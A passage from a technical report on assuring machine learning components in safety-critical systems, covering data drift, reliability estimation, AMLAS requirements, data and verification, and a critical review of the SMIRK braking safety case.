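A learned component can become less reliable without changing at all. Suppose 99.9% of its inputs are ordinary and it fails on one in 10,000 of them, while 0.1% are rare and it fails on one in ten:

pfd = 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0002

Now suppose that a new supplier or a wet winter raises the share of rare inputs to 2%:

pfd = 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0021

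The component is now ten times less reliable. Before the change, it had about a 40% chance of passing 4,603 random tests, which would have supported a claim of 0.001. That claim would have been true when the trial was run but would have become false by the winter. The trial would also have given little warning of this, because it would have included only four or five rare inputs on average.

This is data drift, and it can affect conventional software too, because that software's reliability also depends on the operational profile. Adelard considers learned components more susceptible. Training usually favours the most common kinds of input in the data, so the component tends to be weakest on the rare ones. Adelard therefore wants the definition of the operating environment to include how often different inputs occur as well as which are possible. The causes of drift range from major changes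 in how a plant runs to the slow deterioration of a sensor.

Developers can train on a wider range of data to make the component less sensitive to drift, but Adelard warns that this may reduce its accuracy under normal conditions. Testers can also test the rare inputs separately. They could reject a pfd of 0.01 on those inputs with 459 passes, whereas random testing would take about 459,000 tests to include that many rare inputs.

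### Estimating reliability region by region

Separate testing leads naturally to a model that divides all possible inputs into regions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed one for classifiers. They call each region a cell and add up the contributions of all the cells:

overall failure probability = sum of (chance that an input falls in the cell × failure probability within the cell)

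Their simplest example classifies points on a square. They divided the square into cells slightly smaller than the smallest distance measured between two points with different labels, so that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. This gave 62,500 cells (250 × 250). They used the density of the available data to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, and tested random points in each cell to estimate the probability of failure there.

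They applied the method to three artificial datasets of this kind:

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |

The estimate is lower than the test error each time, by almost a factor of ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. The method may also make the estimate too low. Where a cell contains no data, they take the model's most common answer as the correct one, so a cell that the model gets entirely wrong counts as entirely right. They state that this assumes the model does better than random guessing in every cell. The results do not show how much of the difference comes from robustness and how much from this assumption.

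The margin of error that Dong and colleagues report allows for the limited number of samples but not for the possibility that their assumptions are wrong. For their main example, they give an upper bound of 0.004899 with 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. One assumption is that the dataset follows the operational profile. They admit that it may not, because developers usually collect balanced training data, with plenty of examples of every category.

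Photographs are harder to assess because the number of cells multiplies with every extra dimension, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. With 250 divisions per dimension, two dimensions give 62,500 cells and three give more than 15 million. Dong and colleagues therefore compressed each image into 8 or 16 numbers and examined only a sample of regions. Their estimate then depends on whether the compression keeps the features that matter.

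Even so, the method can show effects that an accuracy score alone would miss. The researchers compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs altered to mislead it. Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability of an object detector for a simulated underwater vehicle. On a real ground vehicle that recognised traffic signs, it lowered average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warned that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

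*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses broader regions that engineers can recognise, such as "rain, strong wind, night". It keeps a separate record of successes and failures for each situation, then weights the results by how often each occurs. If the system is only 70% sure that it is raining, 0.7 of the latest result counts towards rain and 0.3 towards dry weather. A measure of uncertainty shows where evidence is scarce. With the paper's usual settings, it is 2 ÷ (number of results + 2), so it falls from 1 with no results to 0.02 after 98.

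They tried the method on artificial data and on an object detector trained on road images. They report that it exposed weaknesses and gaps in particular situations that a single overall failure rate did not show. If the operational profile changes, engineers can recalculate the overall failure rate with new weights without repeating every test. In the example of drift above, engineers who already knew the two failure rates could have predicted the rise to 0.0021 as soon as they noticed the extra rare inputs.

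This advantage depends on choosing the right situations. Herd and colleagues assume a roughly constant failure probability within each one, which would be wrong if, for example, the detector struggled only in rain with low sun. Using more conditions to define the situations makes the assumption safer but leaves fewer tests for each situation. Three yes-or-no conditions produce eight situations, and ten produce 1,024. Rejecting a pfd of 0.001 in all eight takes 36,824 tests, at 99% confidence for each situation.

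### Evidence from operation

Operating experience avoids the need to imitate the operational profile, because the inputs are real. Engineers can also collect evidence before anyone relies on the component by running it in shadow mode, where they record its outputs but the system does not act on them. Someone still has to check whether each output was correct, and a missed pedestrian is easier to identify than a subtle error in a forecast.

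A strong safety claim for automated cars needs a lot of failure-free driving. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. To show with 99% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a developer needs about 460 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about nine years to cover that distance. A larger fleet could do it sooner, but the developer will probably have changed the software several times by then, and miles driven on dry motorways are weak evidence of safety on icy village roads.

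Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues call this strategy "drive to safety" in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (2019). They consider it unlikely to succeed by itself, especially if the assessment includes security threats. An attacker can choose inputs that ordinary traffic almost never produces, so past safe miles are weak evidence of safety under attack. They would combine experience with other evidence in a structured argument.

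### Why retraining voids earlier results

When programmers change one part of a conventional program, they can often show that the rest is unaffected and repeat only the relevant tests. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious even about this, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and in a safety-critical system there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be.

Retraining can change a model's answer to any input, so there is little basis for a partial retest. Adelard notes that even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a significantly different model. Two versions might each score 99.9% on the same test set but fail on different inputs. Adelard therefore expects that any change to the data, the model or the training process will probably require complete revalidation.

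The cautious rule for counting failures does not solve this, because it assumes that a repaired program is no better than before, but a retrained model may be worse.

The old results can still help if the assessor has good reason to think that the new model is at least as reliable. Suppose the old model passed 46,050 tests, and the assessor treats this as a 99% probability that its pfd was 0.0001 or better. The assessor is also 90% sure that the new model is no worse. The chance that either judgement is wrong is at most 11% (1% plus 10%), so the new model has at least an 89% chance of having a pfd of 0.0001 or better. If the earlier calculation starts from 89% confidence, the new model needs 2,782 passes for 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.001, compared with 4,603 without the old results.

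If the assessor is only 50% sure that the new model is no worse, the same method requires 5,148 passes, and it would be better to ignore the old results and start again. The value of past evidence therefore depends almost entirely on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. An analysis of the change might justify 90% confidence for conventional software. But for a retrained model, Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effects of a change in all but the simplest cases, so testing is also the main evidence for comparing the two versions.

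Testers can reuse the labelled inputs even when they cannot reuse the results. This saves most of the human effort, and running the new model on these inputs may take only minutes. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on the same inputs, those inputs stop being a random sample of future demands, and the model may fit the test set without fitting the plant. A duty holder who expects to retrain regularly therefore needs to budget from the start for fresh labelled inputs that the developers have not seen.

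### Continuous learning

A component that keeps learning in service never meets the condition that the system stay unchanged. The basic formula uses one value of p for all n tests, but this component may have a different p after every update. Butler and Finelli noted that if the failure probability changes over time, analysts have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant one.

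Suppose each test takes five minutes, as at Sizewell B. A trial of 4,603 tests then lasts 16 days. If the component updates itself every night, the trial covers 16 versions, with about 288 tests each. When a version passes all 288, the tests support only a claim, at 99% confidence, that its probability of failure on demand is below about 0.016, and the component replaces that version the same night.

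Developers can avoid this by letting a copy of the component learn in the background, then freezing and testing it before release. This replaces continuous learning with periodic retraining, so each release needs a full set of tests and the component adapts more slowly. If a component does change itself in service, Adelard would limit it to applications that can tolerate anything it might later do.

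## Setting requirements for behaviour that cannot be fully specified

Testers can count a component's wrong answers only if someone has decided which answers are wrong. The specification defines this for conventional software, but a learned component has only its training data, which cover a fraction of the inputs it may receive.

### Adelard's argument

In its 2026 report for ONR, Adelard argues that many machine learning tasks are hard to specify fully. Some depend on human judgement, such as recognising an object in a photograph, and others have a best answer that nobody knows, such as finding the most efficient settings for a plant. Adelard adds that anyone who could state the expected behaviour for every input could probably program it without AI. In practice, developers write a general requirement, such as to identify humans in an image, and collect labelled examples, which may not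 match the requirement. If the labellers mark only people who are standing, the model may fail to detect someone who has fallen over, although the written requirement covers them.

The next premise is that engineers cannot trace their intentions into the trained model, which also weakens production excellence. Even a perfect requirement would therefore not solve the problem by itself.

Adelard's third premise is that nobody can list every way the component might fail. A failure is a departure from required behaviour, so incomplete requirements produce an incomplete list of failures. A component can also meet its written requirement and still do something undesirable, because people interpret general requirements differently. Adelard therefore expects duty holders to base their case mainly on the wider system's ability to tolerate mistakes or to detect and recover from them.

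Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, so Adelard's claim that specifiable behaviour is programmable is too broad. A robot may need machine learning to find a good route quickly, but an ordinary program can check that the route avoids every wall on the map. The claim fits perception much better, because checking whether a photograph contains a person is as hard as finding the person.

### When a partial specification is enough

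Engineers may not need a full specification if they can keep the component's outputs within limits known to be safe. At the steam valve, for example, they could run the old program alongside the learned model and close the valve when either one signals for it to close. If closing the valve is always harmless and 150 °C is a safe limit, they don't have to specify exactly when the model should act. At worst, the model closes the valve unnecessarily, or fails to close it and the old program does so instead.

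Adelard considers optimisation tasks particularly well suited to such limits. The duty holder still needs evidence that the model brings a benefit, and frequent needless shutdowns could cancel out that benefit.

Limits on the output do not work for a pedestrian detector, because either "person" or "no person" can be a dangerous answer, depending on what is in front of the vehicle. Engineers can add rules about what is plausible. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental emergency braking system that runs in simulation, describes checks based on assumptions such as "pedestrians do not fly". A rule like this can reject a false detection, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian the model has missed.

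Engineers can also sometimes prove that small changes to an image will not change the model's output. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that such proofs have been useful but do not yet scale to many industrial networks. The guarantee is also weak on its own, since a model that outputs "no person" for every photograph would satisfy it.

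### Conventional software and human experts

Conventional software has never had fully complete requirements either. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a distinction from the researchers Zave and Jackson between requirements (R), which describe what people want to be true in the world, specifications (S), which describe what the machine must do, and assumptions about the surroundings (D). The assumptions and the specification together must guarantee the requirements:

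D, S ⊨ R

The original steam valve's specification (close the valve at 150 °C) meets the requirement (no explosion) only if the contents are safe below that temperature. That assumption would be false for a chemical that becomes dangerous at 140 °C. According to *Fighting AI with AI* (2025), requirement errors discovered only in operation have caused catastrophic failures.

This weakens Adelard's contrast between old and new software but does not remove it. An engineer could read "150 °C" in the old specification and ask a chemist whether it was low enough, but a model trained on plant records contains no such figure to check.

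Developers who cannot write a complete specification should still write a partial one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that developers have widely abandoned requirements engineering because they believe machine learning is an entirely new kind of software.

Human experts also work without complete specifications. Nobody gives a learner driver a definition of a pedestrian that covers every possible view of one. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) observe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that society may let an accountable person, such as a qualified driver or a clinician, interpret vague safety criteria. When a learned component takes over the task, developers have to turn those criteria into definite thresholds during design.

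A driving test would provide much weaker evidence about a machine learning component than about a human driver. The test works because examiners can generalise from what they see. A learner who stops for ten pedestrians will almost certainly stop for an eleventh in an unusual coat, but a model that stops for the same ten might not.

Incomplete requirements therefore matter most when people cannot predict what will happen in the cases left out. Hawkins and colleagues consider this a particular problem for rare events such as accidents, where developers cannot rely on the data to make up for what the requirements omit.

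Gathering the requirements is laborious because they are spread across regulations, procedures, incident reports and experts' knowledge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that large AI models draft candidate requirements for people to review.

### From a hazard to a measurable requirement

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a six-stage process for building a safety case for a learned component. Developers first decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component, then translate them into measurable requirements for the model. The next three stages cover data, training and verification, and the last covers deployment. At each stage, developers complete a GSN argument template with their own evidence, and they may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. The top claim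 concerns safety requirements derived from the system's hazards rather than the model's general performance. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, set out this principle.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the process with a self-driving vehicle that must obey stop signs. A camera supplies a series of images, or frames, and a learned detector draws a box around each object and labels it. The first stage produces three safety requirements (SR), which would apply equally to a detector built without machine learning. The second stage turns them into two machine learning requirements (MLR).

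| | Requirement | What it is meant to prevent or ensure |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres | Driving past a stop sign |
| SR2 | Report a nonexistent stop sign with a probability below 1% in each frame | Stopping needlessly and being hit from behind |
| SR3 | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | Obeying a sign meant for other traffic |
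| MLR1 | Achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs | Meeting SR1, SR2 and SR3 together |
| MLR2 | Meet MLR1 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign | Coping with varied conditions |

Mean average precision combines recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its reports that are correct. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently. The detector gives each report a confidence score, and developers choose the minimum score for accepting a report. Lowering this threshold usually finds more signs but causes more false alarms. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mean average precision is the mean of this figure over the types of object.

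### How well the figures are justified

SR1 requires 95% because, as Adelard points out, a learned component will not be accurate on every input and so will fail any absolute requirement. If the requirement were to detect every sign in every frame, assessors would have to reject every detector or ignore the requirement. A usable requirement specifies the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance, and someone must then justify the errors it permits.

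Paterson and colleagues explain how to derive the 95% but do not give the figures behind it. Developers could start with how many stop signs a careful and competent driver misses per 1,000 miles. They would compare this with the number of signs on the route to find how often the vehicle may miss one, then consider how many frames show each sign and how many detections the vehicle needs before it responds.

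Suppose a careful driver passes 2,000 stop signs in 100,000 miles and misses one. Suppose the vehicle will stop if it detects the sign in at least one of three frames. If the detector misses 5% of frames independently, it will miss all three for one sign in 8,000 (0.05³), which is well within the limit of one in 2,000.

But misses are rarely independent. A detector might find 19 out of 20 signs in every frame they appear in, and always miss the twentieth because a branch partly covers it. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, this detector also achieves 95%, but the vehicle drives past 100 times as many signs as the limit allows. SR1 refers to "any stop sign", so the 95% may be meant to apply to each sign separately. In that case a single overgrown sign would break the requirement, making it absolute again.

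The SMIRK safety case requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector misses any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. This limits how often misses may cluster, but someone still has to justify the 99% figure.

At ten frames a second, SR2's limit of 1% would allow the detector to report 360 nonexistent signs an hour. The vehicle must therefore ignore isolated reports. If it responded only to three reports in a row, and false reports were independent, it would stop needlessly about once every 28 hours. This filter would not help, however, if an advertisement that resembles a stop sign fooled the detector for several seconds.

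The 80 metres in SR1 depends on the vehicle's top speed and its braking in poor conditions, but Paterson and colleagues give neither figure. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues show more of their working for a similar distance. They assume that a car travelling at 60 km/h loses about 20 km/h each second on a damp road and conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop comfortably. At that rate, the car would stop in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, covering only 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in that time if it did not brake at all.

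Their 50 metres may still be a sensible choice, because it leaves 1.5 seconds to react or allows the car to brake half as hard. A reviewer can find and discuss this error because the assumptions are there to check. But Paterson and colleagues show no such working for the 1.2 metres in SR3, saying only that it depends on road layouts and the way signs face.

Some required accuracy figures come from other documents. The SMIRK safety case requires 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres, a threshold taken from an example that the AMLAS guidance gives only as an illustration. SMIRK's developers report that they validated the figure in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. These checks can show that the detector reaches 93% and that the simulated car brakes as intended, but not that a 7% error rate would be tolerable on a real road.

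### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

A missed detection and a false alarm cause different accidents, so a combined error rate cannot control both risks. The SMIRK developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver could control it by braking. Unnecessary emergency braking could also kill, and the driver could not counteract it. Their safety case allows the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres but to make at most one false detection per 1,000 images. The 7% limit would be much harder to defend in a driverless car, where nobody could brake if the detector missed a pedestrian.

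The balance between false alarms and misses depends on the application. Adelard suggests that false alarms may be more acceptable than misses when a system looks for structural defects, and that a face recognition system for access control could favour refusing entry.

A detector can have high average accuracy and still be unsafe. Suppose a stop sign is visible in 60 of the 36,000 frames that a vehicle records in an hour. A detector that never reports a sign would be right in 99.8% of frames, but the vehicle would drive past every stop sign. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whereas Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph matters more than misreading it as 30 mph.

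Mean average precision is better, but a score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector meets SR1. A detector scores 0.90 if it finds 90% of signs with no false alarms and cannot find the rest at any threshold. Such a detector meets MLR1 but misses twice as many signs as SR1 allows.

The score also depends on the mix of test images. If a detector only just meets SR1 and SR2, it will correctly report the stop sign in 57 frames during that hour and falsely report one in about 359, so only 14% of its reports will be correct. On a test set where half the frames contain a stop sign, 99% of the same detector's reports would be correct.

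Paterson and colleagues propose to justify the 0.90 partly by showing that a box which overlaps the true one too little for MLR1 also breaks the 1.2-metre limit in SR3. This would show that MLR1 is not stricter than necessary. Developers also need to show that it is strict enough, meaning that any detector which meets MLR1 also meets SR3. Developers could avoid much of the difficulty by testing SR1, SR2 and SR3 directly. Paterson and colleagues do suggest comparing misses and false alarms separately when choosing between trained models.

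### Conditions that an average conceals

An overall score can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. The detector that Herd and colleagues tested on road images found 65% of 24,650 people. It found the same share in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and only five out of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are too few for a precise estimate, but missing all of them would have lowered the overall score only from 65.32% to 65.30%.

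MLR2 is meant to prevent this by requiring a score of 0.90 across six varying conditions. Rain, fog and glare each have four levels, while light, obstruction and damage each have three, which gives 1,728 combinations. MLR2 does not specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each combination or only at each level of each condition, which would require 21 checks. The list of conditions also depends on what the experts thought to include. It omits snow, so the developers would have to add it or exclude it from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the vehicle should work.

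AMLAS requires developers to validate the requirements, usually through expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. A demanding simulation would use an artificial detector that makes as many mistakes as the requirements allow and concentrates them on the same few signs. This could expose the weakness in SR1 before anyone trains a model.

Even then, developers may overlook a hazard. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a new hazard. The system could correctly classify a case as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Under a requirement based only on the rate of correct diagnoses, every such case would have counted as a success. The discovery led the team to reassess its original hazard analysis.

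## Evidence from data, training and verification

Once developers have measurable requirements, they need a model that meets them and evidence that it does. Stages 3 to 5 of York's AMLAS process cover this work. At each stage, developers keep records that support a particular claim in the safety case.

| Stage | Inputs | Records | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Data | Safety requirements for the model | Requirements for the data and a justification of them, three datasets, a log of how the team produced them, and the results of checks | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
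| 4. Training | Safety requirements, development data, internal test data | The model, a log of development decisions, and internal test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way, and it meets the requirements on the internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Safety requirements, the model, verification data | Results for each requirement, and a log of how the team tested the model and kept the data from its developers | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development |

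Developers train the model on the development data and use the internal test data to choose between finished candidates. Other people then test the chosen model on verification data that the developers have never seen.

This last dataset is necessary because choosing the model with the best score makes that score misleading. Suppose developers train 100 models, each with a true error rate of 2%, and test them all on the same 1,000 photographs. A typical model will make about 20 mistakes, but if the models err independently, the luckiest will probably make only ten or eleven. On new photographs, its error rate would probably be about 2%.

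### Judging the data

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson say in *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* that a safety argument has to cover the training data as well as the model, because the data serve as the specification. AMLAS users judge data by relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Adelard uses relevance, integrity, and sufficiency and completeness. The table compares the two sets of criteria, using Paterson and colleagues' example of a stop sign detector.

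| York's test | Question | Stop sign example | Closest Adelard principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the data resemble what the component will meet in use? | The images come from Germany, so developers remove signs that do not exist in the UK | Relevance |
| Completeness | Do they cover every condition in the requirements? | Too few images show heavy rain, so developers add synthetic ones | Sufficiency and completeness, which also asks whether there are enough data overall |
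| Accuracy | Are the labels and measurements right? | Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Integrity, which also covers missing data and security |
| Balance | Are there enough examples of each kind? | Developers discard surplus speed limit signs and merge rare wildlife warnings into one category | None, though Adelard discusses the distribution of data separately |

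Such checks can reveal serious problems. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for women too. They also cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced labels chosen by majority vote among three specialists with labels the same specialists had settled through adjudication. A team that kept the original labels would have trained and tested its model on some wrong answers.

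The checks are harder to complete than they look in the table. For example, removing foreign signs does not make German images fully relevant to the UK, because German traffic drives on the right and most signs stand on that side. Completeness is even harder to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues consider 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. At 100 images each, developers would need about 1.7 million images. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot have complete data, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.

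Even if the data meet every requirement set for them, AMLAS users argue only that it is possible to develop a model that meets the safety requirements, not that any model trained on the data will do so. Adelard expects that it will be challenging, if not impossible, to show that such data requirements are sufficient, because nobody understands well enough how the data and the learning algorithm together produce the model's behaviour.

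### Realistic data and enriched data

A model can learn very little about dangerous events from data that closely matches real use, because such events are rare. Adelard gives the example of a system that monitors a plant for leaks. Suppose the plant has 100,000 past sensor recordings, of which nine show a small leak and only one shows a large leak, the most dangerous event. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error, so these ten recordings have almost no influence. Adelard therefore suggests that developers might over-represent leaks in the training data.

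The engineers might stage or simulate 5,000 small leaks and 5,000 large ones, train the model on half of them and test it on the rest. Suppose it misses 20% of the small leaks and 1% of the large ones. On the enriched test set it misses 10.5% of leaks overall. But if nine real leaks in ten are small, then in use it will miss:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1% = 18.1%

The engineers can correct the test result by weighting the two miss rates by the real proportions, but ten leaks are too few to establish those proportions. The correction also assumes that staged leaks resemble real ones.

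AMLAS verification data are also unrepresentative of ordinary use, by design. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect the data to look for realistic situations that could make the model fail, such as a foggy, icy road with a vehicle approaching on the wrong side. These cases are good for finding weaknesses, but a model that fails on 3% of them might fail far less often in ordinary use, so that figure does not estimate its pfd. A duty holder who needs a pfd also has to test the model on a sample in which situations occur about as often as they do in ordinary use.

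### Training and pre-trained models

In stage 4, developers choose a type of model, train many versions and log the reasons for their decisions. For example, Hawkins and colleagues suggest that decision trees may suit some medical predictions better than neural networks because clinicians can follow how each answer was reached. If several finished models meet all the requirements, but some miss fewer signs and others raise fewer false alarms, the developers have to justify their choice by its effect on the vehicle.

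Overfitting is a common problem in training. The model learns accidental features of the training data and then does badly on new inputs. Adelard describes a model that should detect anomalies in medical images but instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples. Developers can reduce overfitting by stopping the training early or penalising complicated models. To detect it, they need test data from other sources, because more images from the same hospital would carry the same name and the model would appear to work.

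Most commercial products start from a model that another organisation has trained, which the developers then adjust with their own data. This usually improves performance when data are scarce. However, Adelard warns that the buyer may not know where the code or the original data came from. The model could contain a backdoor, a planted or accidental flaw that makes it misbehave only in particular circumstances. For example, if a small yellow sticker on a stop sign triggers the flaw, even a large test set will not reveal it unless some of the images contain such a sticker.

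Adelard thinks a pre-trained model may still satisfy the ALARP test in many applications, particularly where the hazard is low and a purpose-built model would take disproportionate effort. It wants the duty holder to know enough about the original training to show that it is relevant. In the stop sign example, Paterson and colleagues start from a network developed for an autonomous truck because they believe the two vehicles will encounter similar driving scenes. An assessor could reasonably ask for evidence of this, since a camera on a truck may look down on signs that a car's camera sees from below.

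### Counting right and wrong answers

The basic evidence in stage 5 is a count of correct and incorrect outputs. Suppose testers show 10,000 new photographs, 1,000 of which contain a person, to the model that stops a site vehicle when a person steps in front of it.

| | Person in the photograph | No person in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports a person | 950 true positives | 90 false positives |
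| Model reports no person | 50 false negatives | 8,910 true negatives |

The testers can calculate several measures from these counts:

- The miss rate is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%, so recall is 95%.
- The false alarm rate is 90 ÷ 9,000 = 1%.
- Precision is 950 ÷ 1,040 = 91%.
- Accuracy is 9,860 ÷ 10,000 = 98.6%.

As with the stop signs, precision and accuracy would change at a site where people appear less often. The miss rate and false alarm rate may stay the same if the scenes are otherwise similar.

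If a model has more than two possible answers, testers use a larger table called a confusion matrix to show which mistakes it makes. Hawkins and colleagues reproduce one for a model that sorts patients with retinal disease into four levels of urgency. The model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while a specialist who saw the same cases did so 20 times. This comparison helps justify the model's error rate, but only for that type of mistake and for patients like those in the test.

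Testers should also repeat the count for each condition named in the requirements. For the stop sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images that show the extremes of each condition and combinations of conditions that human drivers find difficult, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, every form of verification depends on assumptions about the environment that are difficult to specify and check.

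### Robustness tests and mathematical proof

Robustness tests measure how much an input can change before the model stops meeting its requirements. For example, testers can add increasing amounts of artificial fog to photographs. In an illustrative result from Paterson and colleagues, a stop sign detector meets its requirement until the fog reaches 0.5 on an artificial scale. To use this result, someone must establish what thickness of real fog corresponds to 0.5, and whether real fog affects the detector in the same way as artificial fog.

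Failures may also occur at isolated points. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance from the weather, and its predictions are safe at all but three of the values tested. They recommend more tests around those three points, but other unsafe points could lie between the tested values.

Formal verification avoids this problem by using mathematics to cover every input within a range. Suppose a tiny model calculates a score from two brightness values, x and y, and reports a person if the score is positive:

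score = 4x − 3y + 1

If x is 0.5 and y is 0.4, the score is 1.8. If each value can change by up to 0.06, the score can fall by at most 4 × 0.06 + 3 × 0.06 = 0.42, so the model will report a person for every input in that range. If each value can change by up to 0.3, the score can fall to −0.3, and the verification tool can produce a counterexample, such as x = 0.2 and y = 0.7.

Real networks are much harder to verify. In a common design, each neuron either passes on a value or outputs zero, depending on its input. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so the tool has to rule out almost all of them without examining each one.

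Researchers have formally proved properties of small neural networks. Hawkins and colleagues cite a proof for ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system, in which a tool checked that the network would not give inconsistent alerts. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each. The pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the experimental braking system, has about 7.5 million parameters, and its developers relied on testing because they considered it much more mature than formal verification. Many industrial networks are still too large for formal proofs, but Paterson and colleagues identify a method for proving that small changes to an image will not make a detector miss an object.

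The type of input also limits what engineers can prove. ACAS Xu receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers can state a property for a whole range of situations. Nobody can write a formula for all photographs that contain a person, so engineers usually prove that the answer stays the same for small changes to one particular photograph. That proof does not cover other photographs. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little about performance in rain from a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06.

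A vehicle's computer may need a compressed version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely. Paterson and colleagues would therefore repeat the verification on the hardware that will run the compressed model.

### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK's developers, a group of Swedish companies and researchers, published a complete AMLAS safety case along with their code, images and test reports. They believe it was the first complete use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators.

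SMIRK controls the brakes of a simulated car. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects images that look unlike the training data. If the object also passes some plausibility checks, the car brakes as hard as it can. The operational design domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

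All the images came from a simulator. The developers scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, and 20 for each of five solid shapes that should not trigger the brakes. They trained the detector on three adult figures and used two others for internal testing. The verification data contained figures of a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model ran the tests.

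This separates the images more strictly than a random split would, because the detector could not do well by memorising particular figures. However, the 208,884 verification images show only three people, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent photographs.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* gives these results for the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the second network |
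|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. Pyramids caused roughly half of these errors. Most of the others were children it had found but not outlined accurately enough, and braking for them would have been correct. The second network rejected all the solid shapes, which solved the problem, but it also rejected real pedestrians, raising the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

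The published figures show that the complete component failed one of its requirements, although the safety case concludes that it met them all. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the component had them in 2.3%. It passed the developers' test because they compared the result with a limit of 3%.

The average miss rate also hides a problem with the construction worker, who accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, all of them within 50 metres. The verification data contain about 29,000 images of him at that range, so the component missed him in about 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit. The second network may have rejected him because the training data contained no construction workers. The developers analysed children separately as the "most troublesome" group and found that the component met the limits for them, but they did not report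 the same analysis for the construction worker.

Internal testing had not revealed this problem. With the two figures in that dataset, adding the second network increased the misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193. The problem appeared in the results only because the developers had kept other figures back for verification.

The developers also tested the whole system in simulated driving. The car braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker, and never braked for a solid shape. But it hit the pedestrian in two of the 25. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second and barely slowed before the collision. In the other, the pedestrian was 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. The system had detected both pedestrians as soon as the radar issued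 an alert, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented either collision.

The developers warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, and almost none that the detector might mistake for a person. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature. The second network could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects within 10 metres. They believe the requirements would also apply to a real car but expect the work on data and deployment to change considerably.

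### Other uses of AMLAS

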